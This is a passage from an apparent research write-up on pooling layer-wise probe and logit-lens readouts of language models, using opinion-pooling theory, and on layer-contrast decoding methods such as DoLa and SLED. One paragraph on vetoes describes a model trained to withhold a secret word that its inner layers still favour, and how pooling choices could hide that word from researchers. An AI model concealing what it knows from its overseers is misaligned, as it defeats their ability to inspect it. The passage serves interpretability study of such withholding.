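Readouts at a single token position are a partial exception, since those from later layers can draw on more of the prompt. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, describe a similar case in which the head of an intelligence organisation sees all the reports, while each officer sees only some. If the head and the officers all started from the same prior, Elkin and Pettigrew see no problem with adopting the head's opinion and ignoring the officers' opinions. The same reasoning supports leaving out the earliest readouts, whichever pooling rule one uses.

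Even when two layers contain the same information, simple probes on them can pick up different parts of it. If both probes then give 0.7, together they may well justify more than 0.7, so unanimity preservation is no longer compelling. The right pool would lie between the logarithmic and the multiplicative one, at a point that depends on how strongly the probes' errors are correlated. Extremizing, which multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor above one, is a way to choose that point.

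### The case for upco

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, defend the multiplicative pool with an even prior under the name upco. For two people who give a statement probabilities p and q, both should move to

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

They offer Upco as a shortcut. In principle, someone who learns another person's opinion should treat it as evidence and apply Bayes' theorem, but this requires knowing how likely the other person was to report each possible number if the statement is true and if it is false. Upco gives the exact Bayesian answer if the chance of a report q is proportional to q when the statement is true and to 1 − q when it is false. A report of 0.8 is then four times as likely for a true statement as for a false one. Other assumptions with the same ratio lead to the same rule.

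Their main argument is that agreement can be evidence. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor is 97% confident in the dose of a drug and then learns that an equally qualified colleague, working independently, is 96% confident in the same dose. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence even though the colleague has confirmed the result, whereas Upco raises it to 99.9%.

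Upco also gives the same result regardless of the order in which people consult each other, while repeated averaging does not. If someone with a probability of 0.3 averages first with a peer at 0.5 and then with one at 0.8, the result is 0.6. The opposite order gives 0.525. This second argument has little force for layers, because all the readouts are available at once and one can average them in a single step.

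Easwaran and colleagues themselves raise the most serious objection to upco, which is that it counts the same piece of evidence n times if all n people learned it before comparing opinions. They propose correcting this by dividing out what everyone already knew. For example, three friends who know that it is sunny in Southern California 80% of the time, and who each give Saturday an 80% chance of sun, have no new information to share. Plain upco would raise their estimate to 98.5%, while the corrected version leaves it at 80%. This correction is the same as Dietrich's division by the prior.

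It is hard to apply to layers. They share the entire prompt and much of the computation on it, not just a base rate, and there is no obvious way to find out what probability a layer would give from the shared part alone.

According to the abstract of *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), using upco on opinions about objective chances effectively adds the other person's evidence to one's own. Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias. Taj sees 20 heads in 100 tosses, and Ursula sees 80 heads in 200 different tosses. Multiplying their final opinions has the effect of updating on their combined evidence of 100 heads in 300 tosses, although if they started with the same prior, it also counts that prior twice. The logarithmic pool has the effect of updating on only 50 heads in 150 tosses, half of the combined sample.

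Now suppose that Taj and Ursula had watched the same 100 tosses. The logarithmic pool would then be correct, and multiplying would count each toss twice. Successive layers are more like this case.

One can also check upco's assumption on questions with known answers. Upco treats a readout of 0.8 at layer 20 as four times as likely for true statements as for false ones, even after layer 19 has given 0.8. This is implausible for neighbouring layers, because layer 20 will then probably give something close to 0.8 whether the statement is true or not, so its readout adds very little evidence.

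### A justification from scoring rules

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, justify two of the pools without any assumption about who knows what. They start from the way one scores forecasts. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a reward that depends on the forecast and on what happened, and it is proper if forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. The two most common proper rules are the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and the quadratic score, which is

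2P(j) − (the sum of the squares of all the probabilities)

when outcome j happens.

Each of these scores leads to a pooling rule. With two outcomes, the rule averages, over the forecasters, the difference between a forecaster's score if the event happens and if it does not. The pooled probability is the one that would produce this average difference. Under the quadratic score the difference is 4p − 2, which is linear in p, so averaging it means averaging the probabilities. Under the logarithmic score the difference is the log-odds, so averaging it gives the logarithmic pool. For more outcomes, Neyman and Roughgarden do the same with the gradient of the expected score.

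The pool's score is always at least as good as the forecasters' average score. Its advantage over that average is the same for every outcome, and no other forecast has a larger worst-case advantage. For the five readouts, the logarithmic pool of 0.64 beats the average logarithmic score by 0.137 whether the statement is true or false.

This is a mathematical result, so it holds for layers as well as for people. But the comparison is with a layer chosen at random. If one layer is much better than the rest, the pool may do worse than that layer, and if all five make the same mistake, so does the pool. The choice between the linear and the logarithmic pool also depends on how much it matters to distinguish a probability of 0.01 from one of 0.001. It may matter a great deal for a rare but dangerous behaviour, but it probably doesn't for sorting ordinary trivia questions.

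Neyman and Roughgarden also prove that the pool's score is a concave function of the weights when the pool and the score match. Someone with labelled questions can therefore use gradient methods to search for good layer weights without getting stuck at a local optimum.

Elkin and Pettigrew give further accuracy arguments for the linear pool, which make Dietrich and List's verdict look somewhat too harsh. If a pool is not a weighted arithmetic average of the members' opinions under any weights, there is always an alternative that every member expects to be more accurate. The multiplicative pool of 0.94 has this problem because none of the five readouts exceeds 0.85, so 0.85 has better expected accuracy than 0.94 under each of them. The logarithmic pool of 0.64 avoids it, because with two answers any number between the lowest and highest readout is a weighted average of them.

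Elkin and Pettigrew think the test matters when the members have to endorse the result, which layers don't have to do. If the layers' evidence were independent, 0.94 would be the better forecast regardless of what each readout implied on its own.

They also present a result that counts against the linear pool. Suppose someone would adopt either of two experts' probabilities after hearing only that expert. That person cannot consistently adopt the average after hearing both, unless the experts are certain to agree. Many other pooling rules fail the same test.

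Lee and colleagues instead use the logarithmic score to ask whether joining a pool can benefit every part of a network, treating the parts as agents. A part benefits if it assigns a higher average log-probability to outcomes drawn from the pool than to outcomes drawn from its own distribution. No linear pool can benefit every part, but a logarithmic pool can if there are at least three outcomes. This criterion measures how well a pool suits its members, so a pool that benefits every layer could still be wrong about the question.

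### Restricting the answers

A lens readout covers tens of thousands of tokens, but the researcher may only be interested in "yes" and "no". The researcher can restrict each layer to these two answers and then pool, or pool first and then restrict the result. Suppose one layer gives yes 0.81 and no 0.09, and another gives yes 0.001 and no 0.009. Restricted to the two answers, the first layer gives yes 0.90 and the second gives yes 0.10.

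Averaging these restricted probabilities gives 0.50 for yes. Averaging first gives 0.4055 for yes and 0.0495 for no, and restricting to those two answers then gives 0.89 for yes. The logarithmic pool gives 0.50 in either order.

Restricting to yes and no has the same effect as learning that the answer is one of the two, so this is an instance of external Bayesianity. The multiplicative pool also satisfies the axiom here, because L is 1 for the permitted answers and 0 for all others, and raising 1 or 0 to the fifth power changes nothing. Elkin and Pettigrew define the axiom only for information of this kind, which is why they list all multiplicative rules as externally Bayesian. The logarithmic and multiplicative pools differ in this respect only when information makes some answers less likely without ruling them out, as the hint in the prompt does.

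Elkin and Pettigrew also doubt that external Bayesianity is always desirable. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally expert on horse racing and want to predict whether Sugar will win today. Daniel thought it very likely that she won yesterday, and Fang thought it very unlikely. They then read that she did win. Daniel now has the better record, so his opinion about today's race should arguably count for more. The linear pool makes this adjustment. Raiffa proved that pooling linearly and then updating gives the same result as updating first and then pooling with new weights, each proportional to the old weight times the probability that the person had given to what they learned.

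The same formula explains the 0.89. The first layer gave "yes or no" a probability of 0.90 and the second gave it 0.01, so the new weights are about 0.99 and 0.01, and the second layer has almost no effect on the linear pool.

Whether that is good depends on why the second layer put so little probability on the permitted answers. An early layer that has not yet ranked those answers at the top probably has nothing useful to contribute, and dropping it is right. But in Curth and colleagues' family stories, the last layer often ranked a blank line first, perhaps only because of the prompt's format. Giving the layer less weight for that reason would not reflect how well it distinguishes family relations. To count each layer equally, one can restrict the predictions to the permitted answers before averaging, or use the logarithmic pool.

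### Merging different spellings

Vocabularies often contain several tokens for one answer. Suppose two layers give the following probabilities:

| | True | true | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Second layer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Linear pool | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

Both layers give the statement a 0.5 probability of being true and disagree only about whether "true" is capitalized. The linear pool also gives 0.5, but the logarithmic pool gives 0.44. Each spelling of "true" gets 0.4 from one layer and 0.1 from the other, and the geometric average of these is 0.2, below their arithmetic average of 0.25. The layers agree on "False", so averaging doesn't reduce its probability, and the true side ends up with a smaller share of the total. The multiplicative pool with a uniform prior lowers the probability of true further, to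 0.24.

If one adds the probabilities of the two spellings within each layer before pooling, all three rules give 0.5. The linear pool always gives the same result whether one adds before or after pooling, as event-wise independence requires. The logarithmic pool preserves unanimity only when the readouts assign the same probability to every answer on the list, and here they match only on the event of interest.

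Easwaran and colleagues note that splitting one of two answers into two options also changes the prior. A uniform prior over the three options gives the split answer a probability of 2/3 instead of 1/2, so someone who pools by multiplying has to adjust the prior as well.

Layers could easily differ in this way, as the romanised words in *The Latin Substrate* suggest. With the logarithmic or multiplicative pool, it is safest to add up the probabilities of each answer's spellings within each layer, then restrict to the permitted answers, and pool last.

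### How one readout can veto the rest

If one readout assigns an answer zero probability, the geometric average is also zero, whatever the other readouts assign. Dietrich and List avoid this by defining the logarithmic and multiplicative pools only for distributions without zeros. A softmax never produces an exact zero, but it often produces probabilities very close to zero.

If the last of the same five readouts drops from 0.20 to 0.001, the linear pool moves from 0.62 to 0.58, while the logarithmic pool falls from 0.64 to 0.37, crossing 0.5. If the last readout is one in a million, the linear pool is still 0.58, and the logarithmic pool is 0.13. The linear pool cannot fall below 0.58 because the other four readouts contribute that much.

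Neyman and Roughgarden see this sensitivity as an advantage in some settings. If a well-informed weather model gives a hurricane a 0.1% chance and a poorly informed one gives it 20%, the linear pool is about 10%, which is enough to justify an evacuation in their example. The logarithmic pool is 1.6%. They reason that a calibrated model must have good evidence to give such a low probability, so it should perhaps get more weight.

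The argument depends on calibration, which logit-lens readouts often lack, so a near-zero readout from an early layer may mean very little. Setting a minimum value for readouts limits their effect on the pool. With a minimum of 0.01, the logarithmic pool in the example is 0.48, however far below 0.01 the last layer's original readout was. Restricting the answers to yes and no before pooling can also help, because a layer that gives both tiny probabilities may still have moderate odds between them, as in the restriction example.

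The veto matters most when a model withholds something it has worked out. Suppose a model trained never to say its secret word gives that word a probability of 0.4 at four inner layers and one in a million at the last. The linear pool gives the word 0.32. The logarithmic pool, with all other words grouped as one alternative, gives it 0.04, so a researcher looking for the secret would probably miss it. But when a model has obeyed an instruction to avoid a word, a researcher predicting its output would want the last layer to have that veto.

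## How correlation between layers limits what pooling adds

The right way to pool the layers' predictions is somewhere between adding their log-odds and averaging them. Research on combining experts with correlated errors shows how to find where between the two.

### Averaging estimates that share an error

*Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (Winkler, 1981) models experts who estimate the same unknown quantity and whose errors are jointly normal. In this model, the combined estimate is quite sensitive to how strongly the errors depend on one another. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a group of dependent sources provides as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. Clemen and Winkler describe the upper bounds on the group's precision as remarkably low.

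Suppose five surveyors estimate the length of a bridge. Each has an error variance of 100, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.8. Each error is then the sum of a shared part with variance 80 and an individual part with variance 20. Averaging cuts the variance of the individual part to 20/5 = 4 but leaves the shared part unchanged, so the average has a variance of 84. The average of k independent surveyors would have a variance of 100/k, so these five are equivalent to 100/84, or about 1.19, independent surveyors. The average of a thousand such correlated surveyors would still have a variance of just over 80, equivalent to about 1.25 independent surveyors.

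*HalluTracer* uses the same split in a simplified model of its probe scores, where each score contains an offset that all layers share for a given statement, plus noise specific to the layer. A misleading phrase in the prompt could cause such an offset, because the residual stream carries its effect to later layers. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies a similar dependence among experts, which arises because they share information.

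### The effective number of layers

The same reasoning works for probabilities. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the log-odds from n calibrated readouts, and assume an even prior. Assume also that the log-odds follow one joint normal distribution for true statements and another for false ones, and that in both distributions every readout has variance v and every pair has correlation r.

Calibration determines the class means. If a normal score x has variance v, mean m₁ for true statements and mean m₀ for false ones, Bayes' theorem gives the log-odds of "true" as

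((m₁ − m₀)/v) · (x − (m₁ + m₀)/2).

For a calibrated readout, this must equal x for every x. The gap m₁ − m₀ must therefore equal v and the midpoint must be zero, so m₁ = v/2 and m₀ = −v/2. *HalluTracer* cites I. J. Good's history of Alan Turing's wartime statistics for the equality of gap and variance.

The differences between readouts have the same distribution for true and false statements, and under these assumptions they are independent of the average readout x̄, so only x̄ carries information about whether a statement is true.

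The average has the same class gap as a single readout, v, but its variance is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Putting these into the formula above gives

combined log-odds = [n / (1 + (n − 1)r)] · x̄.

The factor in brackets is the effective number of layers. It equals n when r = 0, which gives the multiplicative pool, and 1 when r = 1, which gives the logarithmic pool with equal weights. For any positive r, it never exceeds 1/r, however many layers there are. If the prior is not even, one subtracts its log-odds from every readout first and adds it back once at the end.

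The last column of the table applies the formula to the five readouts of 0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.20.

| Correlation r | Effective number, 5 layers | Effective number, 32 layers | Upper limit | Pooled probability of the five readouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 32 | none | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 4.44 | 5 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.94 | 2 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |

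Even a weak correlation greatly reduces the effective number of layers when there are many. With r = 0.05, thirty-two layers count as 12.5 independent ones. With r = 0.8, a second layer adds 0.11 to the effective number, a fifth adds 0.014, and the next twenty-seven together add 0.05. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) examines how much one more correlated expert contributes and calls Clemen and Winkler's result surprising.

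The effect on ranking is just as small. In the Gaussian model, a score's AUROC depends on the ratio of its class gap to its standard deviation, and pooling multiplies this ratio by the square root of the effective number of layers. If each layer alone has an AUROC of 0.80, pooling five layers with r = 0.8 raises it to 0.82 and pooling thirty-two raises it to 0.83, while pooling five independent layers would raise it to 0.97.

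Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, proves a similar equivalence between dependent and independent experts and concludes that one should either model the dependence or train the experts to be more independent. The second option is limited for layers because the probes, even if trained differently, still read activations from the same computation.

A weakness of the model is that it treats the layers as interchangeable, so the pattern of disagreement doesn't affect the pooled probability. Five readouts of 0.64 would give the same result as the five in the example, where four layers favour yes and the last favours no. If that reversal has a cause, such as a late layer suppressing an answer, it isn't the kind of noise the formula assumes.

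### Why agreement does not reveal the correlation

The r in the formula is the correlation between two readouts given the truth, computed separately for true and false statements. It measures whether the readouts tend to be too high or too low on the same statements. The correlation over a mix of true and false statements is usually larger, because two good readouts both score true statements higher than false ones.

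Calibrated readouts with v = 4 each have an AUROC of 0.92. In a set with equal numbers of true and false statements, the difference between the class means adds 4 to each readout's variance and to each pair's covariance. Two readouts with independent errors then have an overall correlation of 4/8 = 0.5. Putting 0.5 into the formula would count five such layers as 1.67 independent layers instead of 5. If r is 0.8 instead of 0, the overall correlation is 0.9.

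To estimate r, a researcher therefore needs labelled statements and must compute the correlation separately for the true and false ones. These must also resemble the statements of interest, since layers may share more errors on misleading questions than on easy ones.

Agreement on a single question is even less informative. If all five layers give 0.9, each may reflect good evidence, or all may share the same mistake. An error that shifts every layer by the same amount on every statement does not affect r, because correlation measures only how errors vary across statements.

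### When a worse readout earns a negative weight

Real layers differ in quality. In general, the best linear weights are

w = Σ⁻¹d,

where d lists the readouts' class gaps and Σ is their covariance matrix given the truth. Without correlation, each readout's weight is its gap divided by its variance. With correlation, the inverse matrix also takes account of what the readouts have in common. *HalluTracer* uses these weights as its benchmark, since no other linear combination has a higher signal-to-noise ratio, and this holds even if the scores are not normally distributed.

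Some of these weights can be negative, which sounds like a mistake. It is easiest to follow with estimates of a quantity. Suppose a good estimate has an error with standard deviation 1, a poor one has an error with standard deviation 2, both are right on average, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The covariance is 0.8 × 1 × 2 = 1.6. If the weights must sum to one, the variance is lowest when the good estimate gets

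(4 − 1.6)/(1 + 4 − 3.2) = 1.33

and the poor one gets −0.33. The variance falls from 1, for the good estimate alone, to 0.8.

If the good estimate is 10 and the poor one is 13, the combination is 9, which is below both. The poor estimate is probably higher because a shared error pushed both up and pushed the poor one further. The poor estimate therefore helps measure the shared error, and the gap of 3 suggests that the good estimate is about 1 too high.

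Choosing the best weights requires knowing the correlation. The poor estimate should get no weight when the correlation is 0.5 and positive weight when it is lower. If the true correlation is 0.3 but the weights are chosen for 0.8, the variance is 1.69, considerably worse than ignoring the poor estimate. Fitted weights can therefore do worse than equal ones when there are few labelled examples.

For two calibrated layers, the sign of the weight has a natural interpretation. Let the later readout have variance 4 and the earlier one variance 1, and let c be their covariance given the truth. The weight on the earlier readout is then

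4(1 − c)/(4 − c²).

If the later layer carries over the earlier layer's log-odds in full and adds some independent evidence, c is 1 and the earlier readout gets zero weight. The later layer is then like the head of intelligence in Elkin and Pettigrew's example, who has already read the officers' reports. The earlier readout should get a positive weight if the later layer underuses the earlier evidence (c below 1), and a negative weight if the later layer exaggerates it (c above 1).

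With a correlation of 0.8, c is again 1.6, and the weights are 1.67 for the later readout and −1.67 for the earlier one. The best combination is therefore the later layer's log-odds minus the earlier layer's, multiplied by 1.67. Its AUROC is 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the later layer alone.

Either averaging over layers or subtracting one from another can be correct, depending on whether the late layers underuse or overuse what the earlier layers contain.

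### DoLa

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) was designed to reduce false statements in generated text. It favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last. In the paper's example, a question about the capital of Washington State, the probability of "Seattle" stays about the same from layer to layer while that of the correct answer, "Olympia", rises in the later layers, so DoLa favours "Olympia".

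For each new token, DoLa takes the logit-lens distribution q_M of an earlier layer M and the final distribution q_N, and gives token a the score

log q_N(a) − log q_M(a).

For each token, it sets M to the layer in a set range whose distribution differs most from the final layer's. Only tokens whose final probability is at least a tenth of the top token's can be chosen. Without this limit, a token whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million would score very highly.

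With two answers, the score amounts to subtracting the earlier layer's log-odds from the later layer's, so the later layer has a weight of 1 and the earlier layer −1. Chuang and colleagues observed that LLaMA-7B's predictions were still changing in the last layers when it was about to produce a name or a date, but had settled by the middle layers for words such as "was" and "the". They took this as a sign that the higher layers add factual knowledge. They did not derive the weights from error correlations.

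When the last layers move away from the correct answer, DoLa makes the error worse. Among the five readouts, the fourth layer differs most from the last, so DoLa would compute −1.39 − 1.73 = −3.12, a probability of 0.04, compared with 0.20 from the last layer alone. In the letter-counting experiments, where the last layers moved towards a stock answer, subtracting an earlier layer would have favoured that answer even more.

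The results on the first LLaMA models were nevertheless encouraging. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for ordinary decoding and the second is for DoLa. The first two columns show results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. GSM8K is a set of math word problems.

| Model | Best answer ranked first (%) | Truthful and informative (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
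|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 10.8 → 10.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 16.7 → 18.0 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 33.8 → 35.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

The large gains in the middle column come partly from the models answering more often. With ordinary decoding, LLaMA-33B replied "I have no comment" to 38.1% of the questions, which counts as truthful but not informative. With DoLa, it gave that reply to 8.2%, and its share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. In the first column, which depends only on how the model ranks given answers, only the smallest model gained substantially.

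The choice of layer also mattered a great deal. Subtracting a randomly chosen layer gave worse results than subtracting none. On validation data, the upper layers worked better for TruthfulQA and the lower ones for reasoning tasks and long passages. When Chuang and colleagues fixed one layer for all tokens, the best choice for LLaMA-7B was layer 10 on one random sample of GSM8K and layer 2 on another. Contrasting layers did not improve factuality in a small GPT-2 model, and Chuang and colleagues suggest that the method needs a large model that stores distinct knowledge in different layers.

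### SLED and other successors

Das, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, objected that such methods often assume the final layer is the most reliable. They extrapolated the probabilities of important tokens beyond the last layer, and chose the earlier layer by its entropy (how spread out its prediction is), without reference to the final layer. This removes one dependence on the final layer, but the method still assumes that the trend across layers points towards the truth.

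*DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) fits a straight line to each token's logits across layers. It reports gains of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA, 8.1% on the multi-step reasoning benchmark StrategyQA, and 7.3% on GSM8K. The fitted line's value at any point is also a weighted sum of the readouts. For a line fitted to five evenly spaced layers and extended one step beyond the last, the weights are −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. With these weights, the five log-odds in the example give −0.13, or a probability of 0.47. Under this rule, unlike under DoLa, the fourth layer's support for yes offsets much of the reversal.

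*SLED* (2024) compares the final logits with those of many earlier layers at once to estimate the model's "latent knowledge", then moves the final logits a small step towards that estimate. The method assumes that the final layer is closer to the truth than the earlier ones. Its gains reached 20%.

SLED is closer to extrapolation than to a linear pool, because the layers enter through their differences from the final one. *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a later account for Google Research, describes it as a weighted average of all the layers' distributions, and one of its examples does support averaging. In a word problem with a 10% discount, many intermediate layers correctly continue "6 x 10" with another multiplication sign, while ordinary decoding produces an equals sign and omits the discount. The earlier layers give the better answer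 here, the opposite of the Olympia example.

Rashtchian and Juan tested SLED on the newer model families Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and Mistral. On two difficult datasets, it improved accuracy by up to 16% over both the original model and DoLa, and took about 4% longer than DoLa. SLED's settings need to be chosen carefully. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025), which proposes a competing method, used SLED as a comparison. Running SLED on recent models required updating its code, with help from the original team, and searching for new settings for each model.

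### How layer subtraction has fared since

Research on subtracting layers continues. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, has a section on it and lists several methods derived from DoLa, including versions for models that process images. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps DoLa's subtraction and uses the model's attention to choose the layer.

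DoLa has done less well in tests on newer models. According to *PruneCD* (2025), it often picks the earliest layer available in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the subtraction then has little effect on the answer. A nearly flat early distribution would explain this, because subtracting it changes all the scores by about the same amount. PruneCD instead removes some of the model's layers and subtracts the weakened model's prediction, which is worse than the full model's but still informative. A readout is worth subtracting only if it shares the final layer's errors, and a very early readout may share hardly any.

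*How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) found that DoLa gave inconsistent results in language models that take audio as input, and sometimes did worse than ordinary decoding. Methods that altered the audio and compared the resulting predictions generally did better, but their benefit also varied widely between models.

The most discouraging result is that layer subtraction barely improved accuracy on answers a model gave confidently. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tried 24 configurations on 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers. Among configurations that preserved at least 97% of the correct answers, the best corrected only two to four more answers than they spoiled. Stronger subtraction did far more damage, and subtracting layer 35 of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model without rescaling preserved only 1% of the correct answers.

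*The Alignment Paradox* attributes this to intermediate layers containing little information about rare facts, so subtracting them mostly adds noise. The Gaussian model suggests another reason when the subtracted layer is close to the last one. The two layers' log-odds are then almost equal, so a full subtraction cancels most of the information they share, and the answer depends only on the updates between them.

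## When a pooled prediction should be made more extreme

Averages of many people's probability forecasts tend to be too cautious. Researchers often improve them by extremizing, which moves the pooled probability away from the prior. With an even prior, multiplying the log-odds by 2 turns 0.70 into 0.84. The effective number of layers is one such multiplier. Research on human forecasters offers other ways to choose a multiplier, but most assume that the forecasters know different things, which is doubtful for layers.

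### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is too cautious

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives an example with two coins, one fair and one with two heads. Someone picks a coin at random, and two forecasters each see one flip of it before estimating the probability that it is the two-headed coin. A forecaster who sees heads should say 2/3. If both see heads, the right pooled probability is 2/3 if they watched the same flip, but 4/5 if they watched different flips. Both forecasters say 2/3 in either case, so you can't tell from their forecasts alone which pooled probability is right.

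With separate flips, each forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the plain average of their forecasts is not, because it is too close to the prior of 1/2 in both directions. It is 2/3 instead of 4/5 when both see heads, and 1/3 instead of 0 when one sees heads and the other tails.

Ranjan and Gneiting proved in *Combining probability forecasts* (2010) that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and not extreme enough, unless one forecast gets all the weight. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) credits Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera with an earlier version of this result from 1995.

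A short proof for two readouts also shows how large the correction should be. Let Y be 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, let E stand for the average over all statements, and let P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ be the linear pool. If p₁ is calibrated, then E[Y·p₁] = E[p₁²], and likewise for p₂. Therefore

E[Y·P] = w₁E[p₁²] + w₂E[p₂²] = E[P²] + w₁w₂E[(p₁ − p₂)²].

If P were calibrated too, E[Y·P] would equal E[P²], which is possible only if the two readouts never differ. The best straight-line correction stretches the distance between P and the base rate by a factor of

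1 + w₁w₂E[(p₁ − p₂)²] / Var(P).

The more the readouts disagree, the more their average should be stretched. If the equally weighted average of two layers' readouts has a standard deviation of 0.3 across statements, the stretching factor is 1.03 when the readouts typically differ by 0.1 and 1.25 when they typically differ by 0.3. The average therefore needs almost no correction when neighbouring layers have calibrated and similar readouts.

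If the later of two readouts already reflects all the information in the earlier one, their average is still underconfident, but dropping the earlier readout would be a better remedy than stretching the average.

### Two reasons found in human forecasts

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) separates two causes of underconfidence. One is that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. If the best available probability is 0.9, an error can raise a forecast by at most 0.1 but can lower it by as much as 0.9. For example, three forecasters whose log-odds are 2 too low, exactly right and 2 too high would give probabilities of 0.55, 0.90 and 0.99, which have a mean of 0.81. The median is still 0.90, and averaging their log-odds and converting back to a probability also gives 0.90.

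The other cause is that sensible forecasters allow for what they don't know. Someone with one strong piece of evidence may say only 0.6 because other evidence might point the other way. If everyone says 0.6 for different reasons, the group's combined evidence supports a higher number. This makes the mean, the median and the average log-odds all too moderate. In Baron and colleagues' model, missing information leads each forecaster to multiply the log-odds by some c below one, so the correction is to multiply the pooled log-odds by 1/c.

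They fitted factors to 80 questions with two possible answers from the first year of a forecasting tournament on international events. For each question, they split the forecasters by self-rated expertise. The Brier score in the table is a squared error, so lower is better.

| Forecasters | Pool | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
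| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The median needed a smaller factor than the mean, as expected if the median avoids the end-of-scale effect. Experts' forecasts also needed smaller factors, presumably because experts were missing less information. The improvements are probably somewhat overstated, because Baron and colleagues chose each factor to minimise the error on the same questions they used to measure the improvement. In later research they found cases where the best factor was below one, presumably because the forecasts were already much too extreme.

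### How shared information changes the factor

Satopää and colleagues model shared information explicitly. In their model, the relevant information is a large pool of small items, some for the statement and some against, and the statement is true if the items for it outweigh those against. Each of N forecasters uses a share δ of the pool, and any two have a proportion λ of their items in common. The model assumes that all forecasters are calibrated and that the statement has a prior probability of one half.

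The model works with probits instead of log-odds. The probit of a probability is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with that probability, and it behaves much like the log-odds. The best pool multiplies the average probit by

γ·√((1 − δ)/(1 − γδ)), where γ = N/(1 + (N − 1)λ).

The formula for γ has the same form as the one for the effective number of layers, but λ is a correlation over all statements, which is usually higher than the correlation given the truth.

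For the five readouts of 0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.20, averaging the probits gives 0.63. If each readout uses 30% of the pool and all use the same items, the factor is 1 and the answer stays at 0.63. With an overlap of 80%, the factor is 1.24 and the answer is 0.66. With an overlap of 50%, the factor is 1.97 and the answer is 0.75.

Satopää and colleagues tested the model on 123 events and 44 "super-forecasters", people chosen for their accuracy in the previous year of the same tournament. They estimated δ and λ separately for each event from the forecasts alone. The resulting pool had a Brier score of 0.123, compared with 0.132 for the mean and 0.128 for the average log-odds. The gain is modest, but the method required no past questions with known outcomes. They note that teams of super-forecasters often need little or no extremizing, because their members know a lot and share it.

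Estimating the factor this way would be risky for layer predictions. The method treats forecasts far from 0.5 as a sign that the forecasters have a lot of information. An overconfident probe would therefore appear well informed, and the method would make the pooled prediction more extreme when it should be less extreme.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, explain extremizing as removing a prior that the average counts too often. Suppose two people start with no idea how often a coin lands heads, and each sees two different tosses land heads. Each should give the next toss a 3/4 chance of heads, so their average is also 3/4. Someone who had seen all four tosses would say 5/6, because they would count the initial uncertainty only once. Satopää and Ungar (2015) similarly observe that a weighted average does not pool the forecasters'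 information.

Lichtendahl and colleagues show that forecasts that draw on shared information should generally be extremized less, and that in some cases the best forecast is less extreme than the average. They add that statistical models whose forecasts are combined have often picked up similar features from the training data. The same is likely true of probes trained on one set of statements.

### A guarantee when the overlap is unknown

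Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, look for a factor that works reasonably well whatever the overlap. They assume that each expert reports the correct expected value given their own signal, that the person pooling the reports knows the prior, and that squared error is the measure of success. They stretch the plain average, not the log-odds:

pooled value = prior + d × (average − prior).

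No such rule can help if the signals are useful only in combination. Suppose two experts each see a random bit, and the question is whether the bits differ. Each expert can only give a probability of 1/2, even though the two bits together determine the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden exclude such cases with a condition they call projective substitutes, a form of diminishing returns. Roughly, it requires that revealing any one expert's signal never makes a group of experts worse at predicting what another group believes.

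For k experts, their factor is

d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2)/(k² − k − 1),

which is 1.29 for two experts and 1.53 for five, and approaches 1.73 as the number grows. For the five readouts, it moves the linear pool from 0.62 to 0.68.

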